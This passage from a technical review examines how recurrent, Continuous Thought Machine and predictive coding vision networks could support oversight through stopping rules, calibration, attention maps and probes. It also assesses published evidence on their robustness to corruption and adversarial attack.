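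Researchers have only partly tested controllability. Dapello and colleagues designed the VOneBlock so that researchers could switch off individual cell populations, but in their ablations they retrained the network after each change. Those experiments show how design choices affect the trained network, not whether an operator can adjust a network already in use. Switching off the noise after training comes closer, because it changed a finished network, which still worked but lost some of its robustness. In a fuller test, researchers would silence a chosen group of filters in a trained VOneNet, use the filters' documented angles and frequencies to predict which images the network will now get wrong, and check whether its behaviour on all other images stays the same.

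## Recurrent vision networks: confidence that builds up over time

A VOneNet passes an image through its layers once and gives one answer, like an ordinary classifier. A recurrent vision network processes the same image over several time steps and can give an answer at each one. An overseer can see whether the answer settled early or changed late, and decide how long the network may run.

### How the network revisits an image

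In a recurrent convolutional network, a layer can receive input from three directions. Bottom-up connections bring activity from the layer below, as in any classifier. Lateral connections bring back the layer's own activity from the previous step, and feedback connections bring the previous activity of the layer above. With all three, the update is

Hₙ(t) = φ( Bₙ ∗ Hₙ₋₁(t) + Lₙ ∗ Hₙ(t−1) + Fₙ ∗ Hₙ₊₁(t−1) + bₙ )

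Hₙ(t) is the activity of layer n at step t, and H₀ is the image, which stays the same at every step. Bₙ, Lₙ and Fₙ are the bottom-up, lateral and feedback filters, bₙ is a constant, and ∗ means sliding a filter across its input. The function φ rescales the sum and sets negative values to zero. At the first step there is no earlier activity, so the lateral and feedback terms are zero and the network behaves like an ordinary classifier. From the second step on, each layer combines the image with the results of the previous step. Nothing fixes in advance what the feedback means, unlike in predictive coding networks, where it carries predictions.

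Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, used a version with lateral connections but no feedback. It had seven layers and ran for eight steps. They trained it to classify the photograph correctly at every step, so that even its early answers would be usable. To reach a decision, the network averages its class probabilities over the steps so far. Its uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

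E(t) = − Σₖ p̄ₖ(t) · ln p̄ₖ(t)

Here p̄ₖ(t) is the average probability of class k up to step t. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The network answers at the first step where E(t) falls below a chosen threshold, or at the last step if that never happens.

Suppose the image shows a dog, and the only classes are dog, wolf and fox. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

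| Step | Output at this step (dog, wolf, fox) | Average so far (dog, wolf, fox) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 | 0.72 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.95, the network stops after one step and answers "wolf". With a threshold of 0.75, it runs for four steps and answers "dog". A lower threshold therefore makes the network more accurate but slower, though it adds little time on easy images, where the entropy is low from the start.

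### Speed, accuracy and human reaction times

Spoerer and colleagues compared their network with several one-pass networks. They trained all of them on ImageNet and on ecoset, an image collection meant to be closer to what people encounter. The accuracies are the percentages of held-out images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | Ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
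| One pass, baseline | 11.0 | 58.4 | 64.3 |
| One pass, larger filters | 39.8 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
| One pass, more channels | 40.0 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| One pass, more layers | 28.9 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Recurrent, eight steps | 28.9 | 64.4 | 70.0 |

The recurrent network was about 1.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than the deeper network with the same number of weights, but it also did more computation. When the team set the threshold so that the average computation per image was equal, the recurrent and one-pass networks were about equally accurate. The only significant difference was on ImageNet, where the one-pass baseline was 0.7 points more accurate.

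They also built a one-pass network that performs the same sequence of operations as the recurrent one, but with separate weights for each step. It needed 212.7 million weights and was more accurate. Recurrence itself therefore did not improve accuracy for a given amount of computation. Its advantage is that one fairly small network can use more or less computation as the situation requires.

The running time also gives some indication of whether an answer is right. At one threshold that the team examined in detail, the network answered quickly on about half the images and was highly accurate on them. It was less accurate on the images that took longer, so an operator could send the slow cases to a person. But the test used ordinary photographs, and the network might give a fast wrong answer on a damaged or manipulated image.

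To compare the network with people, Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to sort 96 pictures into animate and inanimate objects as quickly as they could. For each network, they chose the entropy threshold that best reproduced the reaction times of some volunteers on some pictures, then tested it on others. The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted human reaction times better than every one-pass network, including the one with identical operations, which could also stop early. No network predicted a volunteer's times as well as the other volunteers' average did. The results show that the recurrent network tends to be slow where people are slow. But at least half the volunteers classified 91 of the 96 pictures correctly every time, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the network is also slow where people make mistakes.

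Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, derived a reaction-time measure without fitting anything to human data. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. In the standard form of this method, the uncertainty is

ε = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

where K is the number of classes and eₖ the evidence for class k. With two classes and no evidence, ε is 2/2 = 1. With 18 units of evidence for "yes" and none for "no", it is 2/20 = 0.1. The reaction-time measure is the area under the uncertainty curve, ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt, so it is large when the network stays uncertain for a long time.

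In the main task, the network had to judge whether two dots lay on the same outlined object. It reached 98% accuracy, and recordings of its internal activity showed that it did this by spreading activity from each dot until the object was filled. ξ was higher when the dots were further apart, and it was also sensitive to obstacles such as narrow passages, as human reaction times are. In another task, the network predicted which basket a ball would fall into after bouncing off ten planks, and ξ again tracked how long people took.

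Goetschalckx and colleagues trained the network so that its state settles towards an equilibrium, and running it for more than the 40 steps used in training did not ruin its answers. Ordinary convolutional networks and a simpler recurrent one did poorly on harder versions of the dot task. A vision transformer could handle them, so the experiments don't show that this network is the only kind that can solve the task. The team excluded the transformer from the reaction-time comparison because it has no steps over time.

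Unlike entropy, ε can be low even when the evidence is evenly split. If the network has nine units of evidence for "yes" and nine for "no", ε is again 0.1, although the two answers are equally likely. A monitor would have to check the balance of evidence as well as the total. The area ξ is also known only at the end of a run, so it can be used to flag a doubtful answer but not to decide when the network should stop.

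Recurrent networks can also learn from rewards when to make a decision. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a noisy discrimination task. The networks learned to trade speed for accuracy and to change their choice when new information arrived.

### The Continuous Thought Machine

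The most ambitious network of this kind is the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025. In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary networks leave out an important feature of the brain, the timing of neural activity. The CTM processes a single image over a fixed number of internal steps, called ticks. The ImageNet version has 4,096 neurons and runs for 50 ticks.

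An ordinary convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features, which then stays fixed. At each tick, the CTM reads from this grid by attention, a weighted average that emphasises some locations over others. A shared network f combines the result oᵗ with the neurons' current activity zᵗ to give each neuron a new input:

aᵗ = f(zᵗ, oᵗ)

In most networks, every neuron would apply the same simple function to its latest input. In the CTM, each neuron i has its own small network gᵢ, which takes the last M inputs:

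zᵢᵗ⁺¹ = gᵢ(aᵢᵗ⁻ᴹ⁺¹, …, aᵢᵗ)

M is 25 in the ImageNet version, so a neuron can respond to a rise, a fall or a rhythm in its input.

The CTM does not base its answer directly on the neurons' current activity. It uses their synchronisation, which measures how far pairs of neurons have been active together:

Sᵢⱼᵗ = (1/√t) · Σ zᵢ^τ zⱼ^τ, summed over τ = 1, …, t

Suppose two neurons both have activities 1, −1, 1, −1 over four ticks. The products of their activities at each tick add up to 4, so S is 4/√4 = 2. If the second neuron's signs are reversed, S is −2. If its activities are 1, 1, −1, −1, the products cancel and S is 0. The CTM multiplies the S values from one set of randomly chosen pairs by learned weights to get the class scores. It uses the S values from another set to determine where to attend next.

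The full formula also has a learned decay that can give recent ticks more weight. Darlow and colleagues report that the ImageNet model hardly used it, as only 3 of its 8,196 output pairs had meaningful decay. Without decay, S is a plain sum, so the order of the ticks doesn't change it. The order still affects how the neurons' activity develops, but the final answer depends on which neurons were active together, not on when.

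The CTM's training loss is the average of its losses at two ticks, the one with the lowest loss and the one with the highest certainty. Certainty is one minus the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This rewards the CTM for being right when it is most certain, without requiring the answer at any particular tick.

### The evidence for calibration and visible reasoning

The CTM classified 72.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Darlow and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ImageNet and do not claim a competitive result. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the VOneNet experiments reached about 75% with far fewer layers than the CTM's feature extractor, although the two models were trained differently. The CTM reached a certainty of 0.8 on about 80% of images, and did so within ten ticks for most of them.

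Darlow and colleagues describe the CTM's calibration as very good, based on plots of confidence against accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they found it better calibrated than an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), a one-pass network and people. The human figures came from the share of people who chose each label, not from anyone's stated confidence.

The confidence in these plots is the probability of the chosen class averaged over all ticks. Including the early, unsure ticks lowers confidence, which could improve calibration because image classifiers are usually overconfident. The one-pass network had no ticks to average over, so a fairer comparison would give it a standard confidence correction after training. The rule for stopping the CTM early would use a different number, its certainty, so good calibration of the averaged probability does not show that the rule is reliable.

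The baselines only partly matched the CTM. The LSTM for CIFAR-10 had about as many weights as the CTM and ran for the same 50 ticks, but the CTM took about 2.4 times as long per pass. The one-pass network was matched on number of weights according to the main text, but on width according to the appendix, so it is unclear how fair that comparison was.

The most striking evidence comes from the mazes. The CTM received a picture of a 39 × 39 maze and had to output up to 100 moves from start to finish. The researchers withheld the position labels that attention models usually receive, so the CTM had to use the picture's content to work out where to look. It solved nearly all the mazes. The best LSTM began to fail after about 20 moves, and a one-pass network overfitted its training data.

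Here the baselines had the advantage in size. The CTM had 32 million weights, the one-pass network 55 million, and the LSTMs between 42 and 109 million. However, the LSTMs were unstable in training and lacked both the CTM's private neuron networks and its synchronisation. The result therefore shows that the whole design is easier to train on mazes, but not which part is responsible. On a simpler task with handwritten digits and one tick per input, an LSTM did better than the CTM. The two performed about equally in reinforcement learning.

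While the CTM works on a maze, its attention moves along the route from the start towards the exit. When Darlow and colleagues ran it for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the path beyond the 100 moves it could output. An overseer could watch this and see where a route goes wrong. Attention maps show where the CTM attends, but not how it uses the information. An overseer could test for a causal link by blocking its attention at a junction and checking whether the route changes there.

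Attention was less consistent when CTMs had to compute the running parity of 64 positive and negative values, which is the sign of the product of all values up to each position. A CTM with 100 ticks moved its attention through the sequence from beginning to end. One with 75 ticks moved its attention backwards and settled on its answers for most positions together in its final ticks. Both methods worked, so an explanation of one trained CTM may not hold for another with nearly the same design.

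### What a re-analysis found

Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, tested the attention maps by intervening on Sakana's released ImageNet model. When he gave each image the attention instructions that the CTM had produced for a different image at the same tick, accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 67.5%. Holding the instructions at their first value reduced it to 48.0%, and spreading attention evenly over the image reduced it to 14.5%.

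The movement of attention therefore matters, but most of it follows the same schedule for every image. Someone who watched the CTM's attention pass over a dog's nose might conclude that it was looking for evidence of a dog, but its attention would have moved in a similar way over a picture of a teapot. In smaller models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, swapping the instructions made almost no difference. Hannagan did not study the maze model, whose attention has to follow a different route in each maze.

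His results on confidence are more troubling for an overseer. The CTM's entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 at the first tick to 0.05 at the last. This may reflect accumulating evidence, but a classifier also becomes more confident if all its class scores grow by the same factor. With two classes whose scores differ by 1, the leading class has a probability of 73%. If both scores triple, the probability rises to 95% without any new evidence.

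Part of this growth follows from the formula for S. If the neurons repeated the same activity at every tick, the sum would grow in proportion to t, and S in proportion to √t. The scores would then triple between tick 4 and tick 36. When Hannagan rescaled the scores to the same overall size at every tick, the entropy no longer declined but stayed between 0.03 and 0.12 from the start.

In another test, he froze the neurons after tick 4 while S kept accumulating. The CTM ended up more confident than normal, with an entropy of 0.022, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 28%. A CTM's rising certainty is therefore poor evidence that it is getting closer to the right answer. Comparing the CTM's certainty on different images at the same tick would remove the effect of elapsed time, and might still pick out the doubtful ones. The rule Spoerer's team used is less prone to this problem, because an average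 of probabilities does not change when the network repeats the same output.

The analysis covers one trained model, and most of it uses a sample of 1,000 images. It does not refute the claim of good calibration, because that claim was about a different confidence score.

### Recurrence or just more computation?

Controlled comparisons disagree on whether recurrence helps networks handle common image corruptions beyond the benefit of the extra computation. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) reports that a recurrent network with 24 iterations beat a one-pass network of equal computational depth on corrupted CIFAR images. The recurrent network needed more iterations for noisier images, reaching 60% accuracy after 6 iterations at a medium noise level and after 13 at the highest.

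*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* compares CORnet-S, a recurrent model of the visual system, with a one-pass network that performs as many operations. After training on strongly blurred images, the two were about equally robust on corrupted ImageNet photographs, so recurrence made no clear difference in that experiment with computation matched.

The type of damage also matters. In an earlier paper, *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, networks with lateral or feedback connections lost less accuracy than one-pass networks when images contained added noise or scattered debris, but had no such advantage when other objects cluttered the scene. Lateral connections helped more with debris, and feedback helped more with noise.

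Some of the benefit may come from training with feedback. In *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a network trained with feedback loops kept most of its advantage on noisy, partly hidden and adversarially altered images when it ran without the loops. VOneNet behaved similarly when its designers switched off the noise after training. If this holds more widely, engineers could train with recurrence and deploy a one-pass network, which would be simpler to inspect but would give no hesitation signal.

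Evidence on adversarial attacks is thinner. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) reports that extra iterations hardly changed a network's error on clean images but substantially reduced its error under attack. The most informative recent test is in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026). It used RAFT, a network that repeatedly refines its estimate of motion between video frames, to judge whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The attacks changed the object's surface texture.

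With twelve iterations, RAFT resisted projected gradient descent (PGD) much better than with one or six. A second attack that uses the network's gradients also succeeded less often as the number of iterations rose. But more iterations did not help against attacks that don't use the gradients, including textures computed to fool other networks. More iterations also made RAFT more vulnerable to fog and jittery motion. In versions of RAFT given coarser images and trained on less data, more iterations had little or inconsistent effect.

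If recurrence made the decision itself more robust, we would expect it to help somewhat against the other attacks too. The extra iterations may instead have made the gradients unreliable. Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained only one network of each design, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the results.

Extra computation can improve robustness without any brain-like wiring. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text before it answers, became more accurate on both adversarially altered images and the unaltered versions when it had more computation. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), the benefit is larger for models that adversarial training has already made robust. On present evidence, recurrence is best seen as one way to apply more computation to an image, and its contribution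 to adversarial robustness remains unproven. Darlow and colleagues did not test the CTM on attacked or corrupted images.

### Using the extra steps for oversight

A threshold and a maximum number of steps are simple controls with measurable effects. An operator can plot accuracy against computation, as Spoerer's team did, and choose a setting before deployment. Hannagan measured how often stopping a CTM early would change its answer, and found that the predicted class differed from the final one for 18% of images at tick 8 and for 8% at tick 40.

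But running a network for longer does not always make it more accurate. In one of Sakana's examples, the CTM reached the right class and then switched to a wrong one. The accuracy of Spoerer's network also declined at late steps unless the team averaged its outputs. Developers should therefore use tests to set the maximum running time. If the running time will vary, a network trained to settle, like the one for the dot task, is a safer choice.

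A stopping rule also gives an attacker another target. In the dog example, the network answered "wolf" because its first output happened to fall below the threshold. An attacker would need to cause only one confident wrong answer, at any step, because the network would then stop before later steps could correct it. Robustness tests should therefore attack the network together with its stopping rule. Requiring the same answer at several consecutive steps would make such an attack harder but would also slow the network down.

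The main drawback is that the changing internal state makes these networks harder to interpret. Hannagan trained separate probes at different ticks, and they identified an image's class, out of 50, with about 80% accuracy from the first tick on. But the direction in the CTM's activity that marked a class changed over time. It resembled its final form fairly closely between ticks 6 and 16, hardly at all around tick 25, and closely again at the end. A probe trained at one tick could therefore fail at another, so a monitor would need a separate probe for each stage of the run.

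The changing state can still be analysed, though. Hannagan used a standard method from the study of recurrent networks. He froze the CTM's memory at a given tick and repeated the update to see whether the activity would settle. It did in more than 99% of cases, and always at the same point wherever he started it. This point moves from tick to tick, with the actual activity following one tick behind, and 77% of its motion is common to all images. An inspector could learn the common path once and then study how a particular image departs from it. Ordinary one-pass classifiers have no such path to learn, but the same method would be of little use on them.

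## Predictive coding networks: correcting predictions layer by layer

In a predictive coding network, the feedback carries predictions. After the network has adjusted its state, an overseer can read the remaining prediction errors at every layer. If these errors were larger on unfamiliar or manipulated images, they could serve as an alarm.

### The energy and the update

Let layer 0 be the image, and let each layer predict the one below it, as in Rao and Ballard's account of the cortex. If xₙ is the activity of layer n, the prediction for that layer and its error are

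μₙ = Wₙ f(xₙ₊₁) and εₙ = xₙ − μₙ

where Wₙ is a set of weights and f a simple nonlinear function. The top layer has nothing above it, so its prediction is a fixed prior mean. The energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

F = ½ Σₙ ‖εₙ‖²

The network lowers F by moving each layer's activity against the gradient. The activity xₙ appears in two terms of the sum. One is the layer's own error, ½‖xₙ − μₙ‖², whose derivative is εₙ. The other is the error in the layer it predicts, ½‖xₙ₋₁ − Wₙ₋₁ f(xₙ)‖², whose derivative is −f′(xₙ) ⊙ Wₙ₋₁ᵀ εₙ₋₁. The update is therefore

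xₙ ← xₙ + γ( −εₙ + f′(xₙ) ⊙ Wₙ₋₁ᵀ εₙ₋₁ )

Here γ is the step size, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and Wᵀ carries the error back up through the same weights that made the prediction. The term −εₙ moves the layer's values towards the prediction from the layer above, and the other term moves them towards values that would better predict the layer below.

Suppose a network has one input, with the value 3, and one hidden unit, h. The weight is 2, f(h) = h, and the prior mean of h is 1. If h starts at 1, the predicted input is 2 × 1 = 2, so the input error is 3 − 2 = 1 and the prior error is 0. With a step size of 0.1, h moves to 1 + 0.1 × (0 + 2 × 1) = 1.2.

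| State | h | Predicted input | Input error | Prior error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| After one step | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Settled | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The state settles at h = 1.4, where the two pulls balance and 2(3 − 2h) = h − 1. The energy stays above zero because no value of h fits both the input and the prior.

Learning reduces the same energy by changing the weights. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of the error it helped cause and the activity that passed through it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in the example would rise by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.028, and the next prediction would be slightly closer to 3.

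Some researchers use this scheme to add feedback predictions to a trained classifier, so that it corrects itself while it processes an image. Others use the energy only to train the weights, and the finished network then runs like any other.

### Adding predictions to a trained classifier

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added predictive feedback to two standard classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. They divided each network into blocks, five for VGG16 and eight for EfficientNet, and gave each block a feedback layer that predicts the activity of the block below. They froze the classifier's own weights and trained only the feedback layers, on clean ImageNet photographs without labels. At each time step, the activity eₙ of block n becomes

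eₙ(t+1) = β Uₙ eₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) eₙ(t) − α ∇Eₙ₋₁(t)

The first term is the ordinary forward signal, where Uₙ is the block's original layers. The second is the prediction dₙ from the block above. The third is memory, which keeps part of the previous activity. In the last term, Eₙ₋₁ is the mean squared error in block n's prediction of the block below, and the gradient gives the direction to change eₙ to reduce that error.

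In the initial experiments, β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01. If a unit's forward signal is 1.0, the prediction from above is 0.5 and its previous activity was 0.9, its new activity before the small error correction is 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.94, most of which comes from the forward signal. Rao and Ballard's model has no forward term, so setting β to zero would recover their version.

At step 0 the network is exactly the original classifier, so any later change in accuracy must come from the added dynamics. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images the network classifies correctly as random noise increases.

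| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNet, step 0 | EfficientNet, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.50 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.00 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

The gains are small, and EfficientNet lost accuracy on clean and moderately noisy images. Its largest gain was 6.6 points, on the noisiest images, and it still misclassified more than three quarters of them.

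Choksi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network pulling noisy images back towards the clean ones it had learned to reconstruct. At the highest noise level in the table, the distance between VGG16's reconstruction and the clean image fell by about 6% over the 15 steps. EfficientNet's fell by less than 1%, although its accuracy improved more, so cleaner pixels explain little of its gain. A more plausible cause is that the activity of its higher blocks also moved closer to the activity the clean image produces.

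On a standard set of 19 common corruptions, the initial settings reduced errors for four kinds of random noise but did not improve the overall score. The overall score improved after the team tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise. In related work on ResNets, the method helped with every type of noise when researchers tuned it to that type, but they struggled to find one set of values that worked for all types. This matters because an operator rarely knows in advance how the next image will be corrupted.

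For the adversarial tests, the team chose 1,000 images that each network classified correctly at every time step, then computed changes meant to produce a particular wrong label. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later steps, with some reversals, and needed slightly larger changes to fool the network. Robustness also improved against HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, though the team tested this on just 100 images and one network. This is better evidence than that from the fly-vision study of RAFT, where extra iterations did not help against gradient-free attacks. Still, forcing one chosen label is harder than causing any error, so these success rates understate how easily the networks fail. Choksi and colleagues concede that their models "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses".

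The results also don't show how much of the benefit comes from prediction errors. Later steps use more computation than step 0 and include feedback and memory as well as error correction. A run with α set to zero and everything else unchanged would show what the error term adds.

An earlier case shows how easily a weak baseline can make this kind of network look better than it is. Choksi and colleagues re-ran a predictive coding classifier that Haiguang Wen and colleagues had introduced in 2018. The one-pass baseline had scored about 60% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the recurrent version over 70%. Small changes to the training schedule raised the baseline to 70%, and adding normalisation layers raised it to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The total reconstruction error in Wen's network also grew over time instead of shrinking. Someone who relied on the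 name "predictive coding" would have taken those errors as a measure of how well the network had understood the image, but nothing in its training had made them one.

One advantage of Predify as a control is that an operator can change β, λ, α or the number of steps without retraining, and stopping at step 0 restores the original classifier exactly.

### Cleaning the image first

A predictive coding network can also alter images before they reach a separate classifier. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) trained a small network to do this on a tenth of the usual training images. They held its input layer to the attacked image until the network's activity settled, then released the layer so that the image could change. The network's energy fell as the image moved towards something the network could predict, and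 the ordinary classifier then received the altered image. The defence requires no access to the classifier's weights.

The table shows the percentage of attacked images that a convolutional classifier got wrong, counting only images that the predictive coding network had classified correctly before the attack. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that produces a chosen label. The other three attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and two simpler related methods.

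| Dataset and attack | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 74.0 | 11.6 |
| MNIST, average of the other three | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, average of the other three | 76.1 | 53.2 |

The impressive Carlini–Wagner figures probably owe something to the images lying just beyond the classifier's decision boundary, where many small alterations would bring them back. Blurring the image also helped, though generally less than the predictive coding network did. Ganjidoost and Orchard say the method is ineffective against PGD and related attacks. On MNIST images that the predictive coding network had misclassified from the start, cleaning made no difference to the convolutional classifier's error under those attacks.

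That group matters because the cleaning network is a poor classifier. It was 74% accurate on MNIST and only 23% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%. If an attack moves an image into a region that the cleaning network associates with another class, settling pushes it further in the wrong direction.

The attacks were also aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step could compute a change that survives it, so the experiment supports the method only as protection against attackers who don't know about it.

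### Predictive coding as a training method

Engineers usually train networks by backpropagation, which sends the output error back through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Predictive coding instead updates each weight using only the activity and error next to it. To train a classifier, researchers fix an image at one end and its correct label at the other, let the layers between them settle, and then update the weights. In this arrangement, predictions usually run from the image to the label, the reverse of Rao and Ballard's direction.

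Letting the activities settle before updating the weights spreads the error across the layers, which could produce different weights from backpropagation, but it is slow. *A Stable, Fast, and Fully Automatic Learning Algorithm for Predictive Coding Networks* (Salvatori, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced incremental predictive coding, which updates the activities and weights together at every step. It successfully trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, under 88 of 96 combinations of settings, compared with 26 for ordinary predictive coding.

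The most relevant result for oversight is about calibration. Salvatori and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and measured expected calibration error, with confidence buckets adapted to the data. On unaltered test images, the error was 0.05 with incremental predictive coding and 0.12 with backpropagation. They then altered the images in six ways (rotation, blur, noise, and shifts in hue, brightness and contrast), each at five strengths. Calibration worsened more slowly in the predictive coding network. Up to the third strength, it was still better calibrated than the backpropagation network was on unaltered images.

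VOneNet's designers did not measure this property. However, the corruption test measured calibration but not accuracy and included no adversarial attacks. The predictive coding AlexNet was also about three percentage points less accurate than the one trained by backpropagation, at 72.4% against 75.6%, or 80.1% against 83.1% with altered copies of the training images added. A network that fits its training data less tightly is often less overconfident, so the advantage may not come from predictive coding itself. A fairer baseline would be a backpropagation network of equal accuracy, with the standard correction to its confidence applied after training.

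*Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz, 2022) compares models that are closer to equal accuracy. It tests graph networks, which classify items using the links between them, on three collections of scientific papers connected by citations. The predictive coding and backpropagation models had the same depth, width and number of weights, and their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point on all three collections. The predictive coding models were better calibrated on each, both on average and in their worst confidence bucket. The backpropagation model was mostly overconfident on one collection and mostly underconfident on another, so predictive coding did more than lower confidence uniformly.

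The same models also stayed more accurate than the standard model when an attacker altered citation links. Byiringiro and colleagues allowed between one and five changes per paper, multiplied the accuracy at each number of changes by that number, and added the results. A model with perfect accuracy would score 15. On the largest collection, predictive coding scored 4.21 and the standard model 1.14, and the margins were smaller on the other two. The standard model's scores came from an earlier publication, and the attacker planned the changes against a substitute model. The comparison therefore shows that attacks designed for another model transfer less well to predictive coding. This is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting an attack designed for predictive coding itself.

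Salvatori was a co-author of both calibration studies, so an independent replication on a modern image classifier would be valuable.

### The stability theorem is about weights

A theoretical paper appears to promise more. Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, state in their introduction that stability guarantees robustness to changes in the input, the weights and the initial activity. The theorem that they label as a robustness result concerns the weights. If W* is the trained set of weights and someone shifts it by a small amount ΔW, then as training continues

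‖W(t) − W*‖ ≤ C e^(−kt) ‖ΔW‖ + O(ε)

C and k are positive constants, ε is the size of the disturbance, and the last term is a remainder of that order. Under this bound, the distance from the trained weights shrinks exponentially, apart from the remainder.

Robustness to an adversarial attack would need a different inequality. It would have to limit how much the output f can change when someone adds δ to the image x, for example

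‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K ‖δ‖

with K small enough that no permitted δ changes the label. Nothing in the bound on W implies this. A network can return reliably to the same weights after every disturbance while those weights misclassify a slightly altered chihuahua.

The result also holds only if the activation function is smooth, which excludes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function that sets negative values to zero in many image classifiers. The disturbance must be small, and the loss and the remaining layer errors must both reach their minimum at W*. Ordinary gradient descent also returns exponentially fast to a well-behaved minimum, so the bound by itself doesn't establish an advantage over backpropagation. Mali and colleagues argue separately that the layer errors smooth the path of training. Their main experiments support faster training, reaching the best CIFAR-10 accuracy after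 about 62 passes through the data instead of 74, but don't test resistance to attack.

Recovery of the weights matters for overseeing a deployed model only if training continues, because the weights stay fixed once training ends. If training continues, the process that repairs accidental damage would also undo a small deliberate correction to the model, unless the training data or the objective changed as well.

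### Scaling up

Until recently, predictive coding worked well only in small networks. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions with backpropagation. The best five-layer predictive coding network matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, at about 89.5% accuracy. With seven and nine layers, the same version of predictive coding fell to 88.4% and 87.2%, while backpropagation improved slightly. With ResNet-18, the best predictive coding result on CIFAR-10 was 70.4%, against 93.2% for backpropagation. On Tiny ImageNet, predictive coding reached 16.0% with ResNet-18, against 58.0% for backpropagation.

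In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identified two reasons why deep predictive coding networks are hard to train. In a standard network, activity can shrink towards zero or grow out of control as it passes through many layers. The energy also becomes very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A step small enough for the steep directions makes almost no progress along the flat ones, so the state takes a long time to settle. They solved the first problem by rescaling the weights according to the network's width and depth. They could then train networks of up to 128 layers, with about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The energy remained uneven, and both datasets are very easy by current standards.

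In 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Predictive coding can therefore now train a useful image classifier, though a fairly shallow one. The main result is about accuracy, and it remains to be seen whether the calibration advantage from AlexNet holds at this scale.

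Predictive coding may lose its calibration advantage if researchers scale it by making it behave more like backpropagation. Innocenti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network without nonlinear functions, their predictive coding method computes the same weight changes as backpropagation when the network is much wider than it is deep. A network trained with the same weight changes would end up with the same calibration. However, their deepest networks were far from meeting that width condition, and the match weakened during training, so real networks may keep some difference.

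There is little evidence from language models. Salvatori and colleagues trained tiny two-layer transformers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Incremental predictive coding did better than backpropagation at filling in missing words (106 against 120) but worse at predicting the next word (143 against 113), which is how current chatbots generate text. Three of its ten training runs on next-word prediction also failed.

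*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer robustness result that can be mistaken for support for predictive coding, but it uses "prediction" in a different sense. Its networks were trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. A standard ResNet trained this way had almost no resistance to strong attacks, and only networks built from coupled oscillators scored high.

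### Prediction error as a warning signal

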